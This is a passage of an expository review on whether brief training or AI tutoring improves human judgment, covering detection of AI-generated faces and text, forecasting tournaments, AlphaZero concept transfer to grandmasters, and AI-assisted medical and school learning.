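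Training helped super-recognisers and ordinary participants by statistically similar amounts, but trained super-recognisers did better than chance, while trained ordinary participants only matched it. The University of Reading's headline, *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* (2025), therefore overstates the benefit for most readers, who would still do no better than chance after the training. Being a super-recogniser improved performance about as much as the training did, and trained super-recognisers did best.

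Trained participants also looked at each face for nearly twice as long, so some of their improvement may have come from taking more care, which could fade sooner than knowledge of what to look for.

Other lessons about visual flaws have had modest effects. According to Gray and colleagues, Nightingale and Farid (2022) found an improvement of about 10% from a similar lesson with feedback on every face. Bray and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of training. All three trained groups scored around 60%, compared with 51% for an untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a randomised trial of 184 people in which the trained group finished only 2.79 percentage points ahead. That group became better at recognising fake faces but worse at recognising real ones, which suggests that much of the change was a greater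 tendency to call any face fake.

### Correcting a mistaken rule

Ordinary untrained participants picked the fake face from a pair only 42% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so they must have seen some difference between real and fake faces and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Miller and colleagues suggest that AI faces look more average and familiar than real ones, and that people take these qualities as signs of a real person. If so, teaching people to treat these qualities as signs of a fake should help more than teaching them to check teeth and hair.

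Two research groups have built such courses. Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham (2024), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested one called DISCERN-AI in four experiments with 661 people. It teaches that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be fake, that memorable ones are more likely to be real, and that smooth skin and smiles are not useful clues. People scored below chance without the course and above chance after it. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) adds that the full session takes 15 to 20 minutes, and that trained people caught more fakes while wrongly rejecting fewer real faces. A change in how readily people called faces fake could not by itself have produced both improvements.

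Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, drew people's attention to six overall qualities, including symmetry, distinctiveness and expressiveness, without telling them how to use these. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen before, and average accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers ruled out practice as the explanation by having people take the test twice without training. Confidence matched accuracy only after the training. Accuracy can double only if it starts at 50% or below, so much of this gain probably came from correcting a mistaken belief. Evaluators who already do reasonably well probably would not gain as much.

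This may also help explain why Clark and colleagues had so little success. Their workers' reasons contradicted one another, so a short lesson had no common error to correct. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine.

### When the generator changes

Teaching people to spot flaws in generated faces helps only while generators still produce those flaws. Middle teeth and odd hairlines come from how a particular generator works, and its developers have good reason to fix them. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026) points out that such clues can vanish with a software update or even a different prompt. Gray and colleagues expect the benefits of training to shrink for this reason, and they cite research on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces. Robertson and colleagues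 (2018) improved detection by teaching people to look for blurred hair and jawlines. Kramer and colleagues (2019) removed those flaws, taught people to look for subtler ones, and found no benefit from the training.

People may not notice that their knowledge is out of date. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research in which many people still relied on old visual cues and overestimated their ability.

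The skill of spotting machine-made text can fail suddenly when a new model comes out. One of the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study caught 87% of articles by GPT-4o, 93% of GPT-4o articles that the researchers had paraphrased, and all of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, and the same expert caught only 17% of its articles, mainly because the expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and o1-pro used both.

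The researchers then asked the experts to list their clues, compiled these into a guide and prompted o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. The same annotator caught none of these articles, while each of the other four still caught at least 87%. Because the experts relied on different clues, their majority vote still worked when one of them failed. But they weren't told which answers were wrong, so the annotator who failed had no way to find out. If feedback stops when a course ends, trainees can't learn from it that the next model has changed.

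Lessons about overall impressions may last longer. Dawel and colleagues argue that these impressions reflect biases built into generative AI, which tends to produce typical faces. Developers could still try to make the faces less typical. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that the training has worked on StyleGAN faces, but the team does not yet know whether it works on other AI-generated faces.

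Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of pictures from current diffusion models. After the lesson, 32 intelligence analysts were better at telling these pictures from photographs. An up-to-date lesson can therefore still work on newer images, but this result does not imply that an older lesson would.

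The best evidence that the benefit lasts comes from two experiments in DISCERN-AI, in which people who took a shortened course still performed above chance 20 days later. However, all the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a system even older than the one Gray and colleagues used. No published trial appears to have trained people on one generator and tested them weeks later on images from a newer one.

### Who made it and whether it is right

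Most evaluators already know that a machine produced the work, and their job is to decide whether it is good. The trials on text do not measure how well people can judge quality. Milička and colleagues even told GPT-4o that its passages did not need to be factually correct. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because their annotators seemed to rarely use it as a clue.

A text's origin is not a good guide to its quality either. Wang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred machine-written text about as often as human-written text, and tended to favour the machine-written text when they could not tell the two apart. An evaluator who learned to recognise and distrust an AI style might start marking down correct answers.

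Software can also identify much machine-made material. Computer models using the same cues as DISCERN-AI reached 94% accuracy, according to the University of Southampton, and one commercial detector matched the majority vote of Russell and colleagues' experts.

The more useful finding for evaluators is that frequent corrections can expose a misleading cue and the false confidence that comes with it. Training may also redirect attention. When Clark and colleagues asked workers to explain their answers, remarks about content made up 25% of the reasons without training and 50% after the practice texts, while remarks about style and grammar became less common. A greater focus on content suits fact-checking, but it did little for accuracy in this task.

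Trainees are much harder to correct when they are judging whether an answer is right. The experimenters knew where every face and passage had come from, but an expert may need hours to find a mistake in a legal argument or a long program. The mistake may also look just like sound work, leaving no common cue for a short course to teach. In some fields, even an expert cannot give the answer the same day. Forecasters, for example, may wait months to find out whether they were right.

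## Forecasters trained to judge probabilities

Forecasters have to wait to learn what happened, and even then a single outcome is little evidence of how good their judgment was. If someone gives a government a 30% chance of falling and it falls, that alone doesn't show whether 30% was a sensible estimate. Yet the best-known evidence that a short course can improve general judgment comes from forecasting.

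In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them while it competed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed.

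### Scoring a probability

The team used the Brier score, which measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability that the event will happen, and let x be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

> Brier score = (p − x)² + [(1 − p) − (1 − x)]² = 2(p − x)²

Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Suppose a forecaster gives each of two events a 90% chance, and only the first happens. The first forecast scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and the second scores 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, for an average of 0.82. Someone who answered 50% both times would average 0.50, a better score.

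Under this rule, people score best by stating the probability they really believe. When the volunteers said 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that record gives an average score of 0.60. If they had said 70% in the same cases, they would have averaged a better 0.42 without knowing anything more about the events.

The Brier score also separates calibration from resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who knows that 20% of the events in a set happen, and answers 20% for each one, has perfect calibration but no resolution.

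### A 45-minute lesson

In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of three training groups and one of three ways of working. A third got no training. Another third learned to imagine different futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. The rest learned to handle probabilities by starting from a reference class (how often similar events have happened before), averaging estimates from polls, models and experts, and watching for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes, and forecasters could return to the material whenever they liked.

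Both courses improved accuracy, and the one on probabilities helped more. It improved both calibration and resolution, so the forecasters did more than become less confident. Trained people were still more accurate after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how early people made their first forecast and how often they updated it. In the second year, some people in the untrained group had taken the other course the year before, which probably made the benefit of training look smaller than it was.

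The team's later article, *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), covers all four years of the tournament. Forecasters trained in probabilities had Brier scores 10% better than those of untrained forecasters in the first year, 12% better in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so it doesn't show what the course did for people who soon lost interest.

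The benefit of training lasted through each season of eight to ten months, on questions the forecasters had not seen in training. This is close to what Trattner's Epistemic Transfer Effect measures, and the test ran much longer than those in most training studies. But the team revised the lesson between years, so the gains over four years don't show that the effect of a single lesson lasts that long.

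Experience alone improved accuracy less than training did. Forecasters returning from an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, whether both groups were trained or both untrained. The returning forecasters had seen their scores, but a score that arrives months later and is averaged over many questions may not show a person what to change. Kahneman and Klein's requirement for usable feedback would explain this. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but this may be because they were keener or better informed.

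### Training, teamwork and selection

The researchers also tested whether people forecast better together. Some forecasters worked alone, while others shared information and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. For the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in five elite teams of twelve. The table shows second-year Brier scores for forecasts made at three points while a question was open.

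| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the score by 0.03 or 0.04 and teamwork lowered it by 0.07 or 0.08. Superforecasters scored another 0.09 below the trained teams. Selection was therefore associated with the largest difference, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) calls it the winning strategy.

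However, the team did not choose the superforecasters at random, so the 0.09 does not isolate the effect of any one cause. Luck cannot explain much of it, since lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average the next year and these did not. But the superforecasters also had able colleagues and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. Frequent updating improves a score that is averaged over every day a question is open, although the superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week, when they had had little time to update.

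To copy the strategy, an employer would first have to score many people for a year. A 45-minute course has a smaller effect, but it is cheap and works with existing staff.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 online participants to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on the last day of 2023. They randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. One was told to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's chatbot used a much weaker model and was told not to forecast.

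The good assistant reduced people's errors by 24% and the deliberately poor one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is odd, because the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, distorted the result, and many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude it only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants needs another test.

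Even so, bad advice seems to have helped people more than a chatbot that refused to forecast. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that most people have no idea how many flights operate in a day, so even a figure that is wrong by half is better than a wild guess.

The poor assistant made group forecasts less accurate, at least when the Bitcoin question is excluded. Individuals who used it had smaller errors than the control group, but the median of their forecasts was further from the truth than the control group's median. Combining forecasts cancels out errors in different directions but not shared ones, and people who consult the same biased adviser are more likely to make the same errors. A developer that gives all its evaluators the same assistant could therefore get a worse combined verdict even if each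 evaluator becomes more accurate.

The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so it does not show how much the assistants helped compared with having none. It also did not test how well people forecast after losing the assistant, and there seems to be no forecasting trial that does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no sign that AI models' characteristic errors had spread to forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. But these forecasters were experienced and strongly interested in calibration, and they were not randomly assigned to use or avoid AI.

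The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of a game in which players try to finish with the most discs. AI help clearly improved play while it was available, but players who had received it showed no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Those who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone. People who often explained their own reasoning to the AI did better afterwards, but this may be because explaining helps people learn or only because stronger players explain more. It is unknown whether any of these results hold for forecasting.

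### AI catches up with the best forecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed every AI model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

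Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them to later questions. The superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although much of their skill came from teamwork and updating. An AI system may also copy the market price it is shown. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

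Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. It compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

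Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now considers it close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville has since worked with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but that conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are still open.

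The best human forecasters and the best AI systems now perform about equally well, but the AI systems improved much faster. An hour of training improved human scores by roughly a tenth, and further years of participation added little detectable improvement. The AI systems closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year.

### Missing knowledge

Superforecasters have done poorly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

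Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but several were still far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure by July. Forecasters were right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

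This was not a controlled experiment. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them depended on how fast AI would improve, so a single mistaken belief could have caused most of the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and Todd often settled on a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Training in probability would probably have encouraged this, since it teaches people to consult past rates and average different estimates, but it could not have taught Todd which trend to trust. Todd also had to learn that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since then.

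The Good Judgment Project's results also suggest that its course added little to forecasters' knowledge. In the third year, the team added a section on politics, covering powerful individuals, institutions and unexpected events, but the overall benefit of training was no larger than before. When trained forecasters later noted which principles they had used, using reference classes was associated with better scores, but using the political principles was not. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) nevertheless lists political knowledge among the main predictors of accuracy, and the volunteers began with more of it than the general population. Nobody has shown that the same course would help people who know little about the subject.

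Reference classes are also least useful when something unusual happens. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without incident. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored worse on the question (1.44) than untrained individuals (1.31), roughly the scores for answering 15% and 19% throughout. This shows how little the method helps when nobody has the crucial information, but it doesn't count against the training, because a good method will sometimes lose to a worse one on a single question.

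General forecasting skill can still make up for a lack of specialist knowledge in many fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By Todd's count, AI progress since then has been an exception.

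An evaluator who took a similar course might learn to report 70% confidence in a proof instead of 100%. That would help a developer decide which proofs to send to a specialist, but the evaluator would need to know more mathematics to find a mistake in the proof.

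## Chess grandmasters, medical students and pupils taught by AI

An AI system that is better than people at mathematics, medicine or chess might teach them some of what a course in probability leaves out, perhaps including ideas that no person has had. Researchers have tried to teach people such new ideas in chess, where programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades.

### Finding new ideas inside AlphaZero

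AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how a game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for strategic ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

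For each chess position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a vector, another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present in the position.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training. In each position, AlphaZero's search had explored one line of play that it preferred and others that it rated lower. The researchers looked for the simplest vector v that favoured the preferred line at every step:

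> make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) for those after t moves of a worse one. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero, which removes whatever doesn't help to separate the two lines. An all-zero vector would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the scores must differ by some margin. For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

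This produced many vectors, some of which described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore checked whether another program could learn each idea. They used an early version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a much stronger player may improve its play in general. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the ideas.

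The researchers then checked the ideas for novelty. They derived one set of mathematical building blocks from the activations for AlphaZero's games and another from the activations for grandmasters' games. They kept an idea only if, whatever number of blocks they used, AlphaZero's set reproduced it more accurately than the human set did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas. "Novel" therefore means poorly represented in a sample of human games, and some player may still have had the idea.

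### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and then solved new puzzles that used the same ideas. Nobody explained the ideas in words or said which puzzles shared an idea. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
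|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Of the 13 ideas tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, so they did not choose easier ones for the second. But with only about four puzzles per idea in each test, luck could easily change a score.

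The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange, complicated moves without learning the particular ideas. They think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. It would have helped to have a second group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the comparison program did. The experiment shows that a few of the world's best players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after a short period of study. Nobody tested whether they still did so months later.

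The ideas are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later it could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, because the pawn move had weakened the black king. Another puzzle for the same idea begins with a quiet queen move and leads to an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it's not clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this idea went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two.

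If examples can teach people an idea that nobody can explain, evaluators could learn some of the concepts an AI uses before researchers can describe them. However, AlphaZero supplied both the examples and the reference answers. This matters little in chess, because AlphaZero's moves win games. An evaluator who learned from a language model what a good legal argument looks like would have no similar check, and might also learn the model's mistakes.

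### Did Go players learn to think or to copy?

Studies of Go, an older and more complex board game, offer evidence from far more than four players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs of similar strength became freely available the next year. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have made. Human decisions improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived.

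Professionals make these decisions in competition, without a program's help. But players can memorise a program's opening moves and repeat them in a tournament, which takes no new judgment. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of an algorithm like AlphaGo's successor, and suggests that players may be copying. A copied move scores well whether or not the player understands it, so the measure of quality doesn't distinguish copying from understanding.

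Shin and colleagues also found that players made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and that these new moves became associated with better decisions. They suggest that AI prompted players to abandon tradition and explore. That is possible, but players could also have learned moves new to human play from a program. A stronger test of independent judgment would use late-game positions, which nobody could have prepared for, or good moves that differ from the program's choice.

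There is clearer evidence that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players serving in the army had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The article also reports a separate analysis in which the quality of human moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

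Even after these gains, people remained far weaker than the machines. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and by that formula the best human would win fewer than one game in a thousand against AlphaGo Zero.

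### Medical students reading lung scans

Go players chose how to study, so it is hard to tell what they learned from. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled when learners saw an AI's prediction in two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. The learners were medical trainees with little experience of reading scans.

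In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases of suspected lung cancer. In half of the workshops, an AI system had outlined the suspicious spot on each scan, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as volume. In the other half, the same instructor covered the same cases without the AI's output. Each trainee then judged 30 new scans, either with or without the AI.

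Half of the 30 scans showed cancer. The reference answers came from tissue examined after surgery or, for harmless spots, from three years without significant change. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%).

| AI in workshop | AI while judging new scans | Accuracy | Share of cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 79% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 75% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 83% |

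The trainees who had AI only in the workshop judged the new scans alone, so their scores show what it taught them. They scored 3.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3) than trainees from the ordinary workshop, or about one more correct scan out of 30. This small gain is what Trattner calls a positive Epistemic Transfer Effect. The test came soon after the workshop, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasted. An experienced radiologist who marked the scans and estimated the probabilities might have taught the trainees just as much.

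Having the AI available while judging made a bigger difference, adding 7.7 points for trainees from the ordinary workshop and 10.3 points for those from the AI workshop. Even trainees who had AI in both the workshop and the judging were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the kinds of mistakes changed. Trainees who had AI only while judging raised fewer false alarms than those who never had AI, but missed more cancers (29% compared with 21%). The drop for trainees who had AI only in the workshop and the slight improvement for those who had it at both stages could both be due to chance. A hospital might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and a developer might make the same choice when its evaluators look for dangerous outputs.

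### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

The AI workshop made trainees follow the AI's good advice more often, but it didn't make them better at noticing bad advice. Among trainees who had the AI while judging scans, those from the AI workshop rejected its correct verdicts 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those from the ordinary workshop. The two groups caught its errors at almost the same rate, 65.5% after the AI workshop and 66.7% after the ordinary one.

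He and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by counting the AI as predicting cancer only when it put the probability above 95%. By that definition, trainees from the AI workshop overruled a mistaken AI more often, 81% of the time compared with 71%. But the stricter definition also raises the number of AI "mistakes" from five scans to 13. If the AI gave a real cancer an 80% probability, it now counts as having missed the cancer, and a trainee who agreed with the 80% estimate counts as having overruled it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people can catch an AI's errors.

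The trainees' confidence is better evidence of learning. Among those who judged the scans alone, the average gap between a trainee's confidence and accuracy was 13.6 points after the ordinary workshop and 10.2 after the AI workshop.

### Taking the AI away halfway through

In their second experiment, He and colleagues tested whether people can learn from an AI while using it on the job. They recruited 240 new trainees, all of whom judged the last 15 of the 30 scans alone. Trainees who had used the AI for the first 15 scans were right on 87.7% of the last 15, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had it.

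This effect is surprisingly large. Trainees who lost the AI beat their control group by 9.9 points, while trainees in the first experiment who kept it throughout beat theirs by 7.7. The two experiments involved different people, and the second counted only half of the scans, so the figures are not directly comparable. The experiment also needs repeating at another hospital before anyone relies on the size of the benefit.

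A third group used AI only during the workshop, in a simpler form that showed the suspicious spot and the probability of cancer but none of the measurements. They later scored 82.4% on their own, 4.7 points above the control group. He and colleagues conclude that trainees can work out for themselves which features matter if they see enough scans paired with good estimates. The grandmasters similarly learned from AlphaZero's moves without an explanation.

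The researchers also tested whether trainees made the same mistakes as one another. They simulated committees of three trainees from the same group, decided each scan by majority vote, and compared the committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members had erred independently. If three members have accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, the accuracy of an independent committee is:

> P = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁(1 − p₂)p₃ + (1 − p₁)p₂p₃

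The further the real committee falls below P, the more its members' mistakes overlap.

| Experiment and use of AI | Individual | Committee | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: none | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| First: workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| First: while judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| First: both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Second: none | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
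| Second: first 15 scans, then removed | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Second: simpler AI in workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

Committees of trainees who had AI both in the workshop and on real cases were more accurate than the AI alone, even though the average member was not. Using the AI on real cases made people's mistakes overlap less, while seeing it only in the workshop made them overlap slightly more. He et al. suggest that everyone in a workshop learns the same approach, whereas people who compare their own view of each case with the AI's develop their own.

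In the forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, by contrast, a biased assistant seems to have pushed people towards the same errors. The medical trainees had a better adviser and often disagreed with it. An employer would have to measure whether sharing an AI tutor makes evaluators think alike.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

The best-known experiment on AI tutoring had a less encouraging result. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils learning mathematics. Some practised in the ordinary way, some with a chatbot that would supply answers, and some with a tutor version that guided them towards a solution instead. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports the scores relative to ordinary practice:

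| Practice method | Score during practice | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are proportions of the control group's score, not percentage points. If the control group had scored 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, pupils with the guided tutor would have scored about 91 in practice and about 40 in the exam. Their teachers could have believed these pupils had mastered the material when they had learned no more than the control group. This is an extreme case of the gap between performance and learning that Soderstrom and Bjork described.

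The guided tutor avoided the harm that the open chatbot caused, but an employer who wanted better evaluators would have gained nothing lasting from it. The experiment also covered particular topics and used a chatbot that is now old, so neither result necessarily applies to AI in schools generally.

### Help on demand

An AI tutor may fail because learners use it at the wrong moments. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 chess students trained for 12 weeks. All received AI tips at key moments chosen by the system. The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a button to ask for help whenever they wanted.

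Students who had a button to ask for help played better during training but learned less. Their performance improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, compared with 64% for students who had only the system's tips. Students with the button used it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much.

They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made training less rewarding. Playing less can't easily explain the whole difference. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%, not 30%. The rest seems to come from how they used the help. The losses came from asking about problems that were difficult but within the student's reach, where effort teaches most. Asking about very easy or very hard problems did little damage.

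Unlimited AI help did less harm to more motivated students, but not to stronger players. So an employer can't assume that experienced evaluators will know when to stop asking AI for help. Because both groups received some AI help, the experiment shows that unlimited help is worse than limited help but doesn't show whether limited help is better than none.

When learners choose their own feedback, they may choose the wrong kind. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess site. Players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after a success than after a failure, yet their play improved after feedback on failures and worsened after feedback on successes. Players were not randomly assigned to receive feedback, so other differences between them may explain part of this. Even so, it would be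 easy to design an assistant that shows evaluators the verdicts they got wrong without being asked.

### Why the same kind of help had opposite effects

After using an AI that gave them its answer, medical trainees became better at working alone, while pupils became worse. He and his colleagues think the results differed because of what people had to do with the answer. A pupil can copy out a complete solution without reading the question, and programmers can do much the same with code, but a trainee still had to look at the scan and give a verdict.

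This can't be the full explanation, because trainees could also have copied the AI by answering "cancer" whenever the probability was above 50%, and most didn't. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs, and they offered a cash prize to the top 3%. The trainees may have been more careful than pupils doing practice problems.

The studies also differed in what learners had without AI. Pupils in the control group had ordinary classroom practice, which already teaches mathematics fairly well. He and colleagues don't mention correcting trainees while they judged the 30 scans, so trainees without AI may have had no way to discover their mistakes. An opinion that is right five times out of six is much better than no feedback. Many evaluators of AI outputs are in the same position, and even an imperfect AI could be a useful teacher for them.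 But they could also learn the AI's mistakes, because they would have nothing else to compare it with.

Some evidence from ordinary work supports this. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant, and they kept some of the gain when it was temporarily unavailable. They could see how customers reacted to each suggested reply, a kind of feedback that pupils copying a solution don't get. But nobody has randomly varied the feedback, the effort required and the ease of copying in a single experiment, so it's unclear which matters most.

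### Tutors for people who check AI

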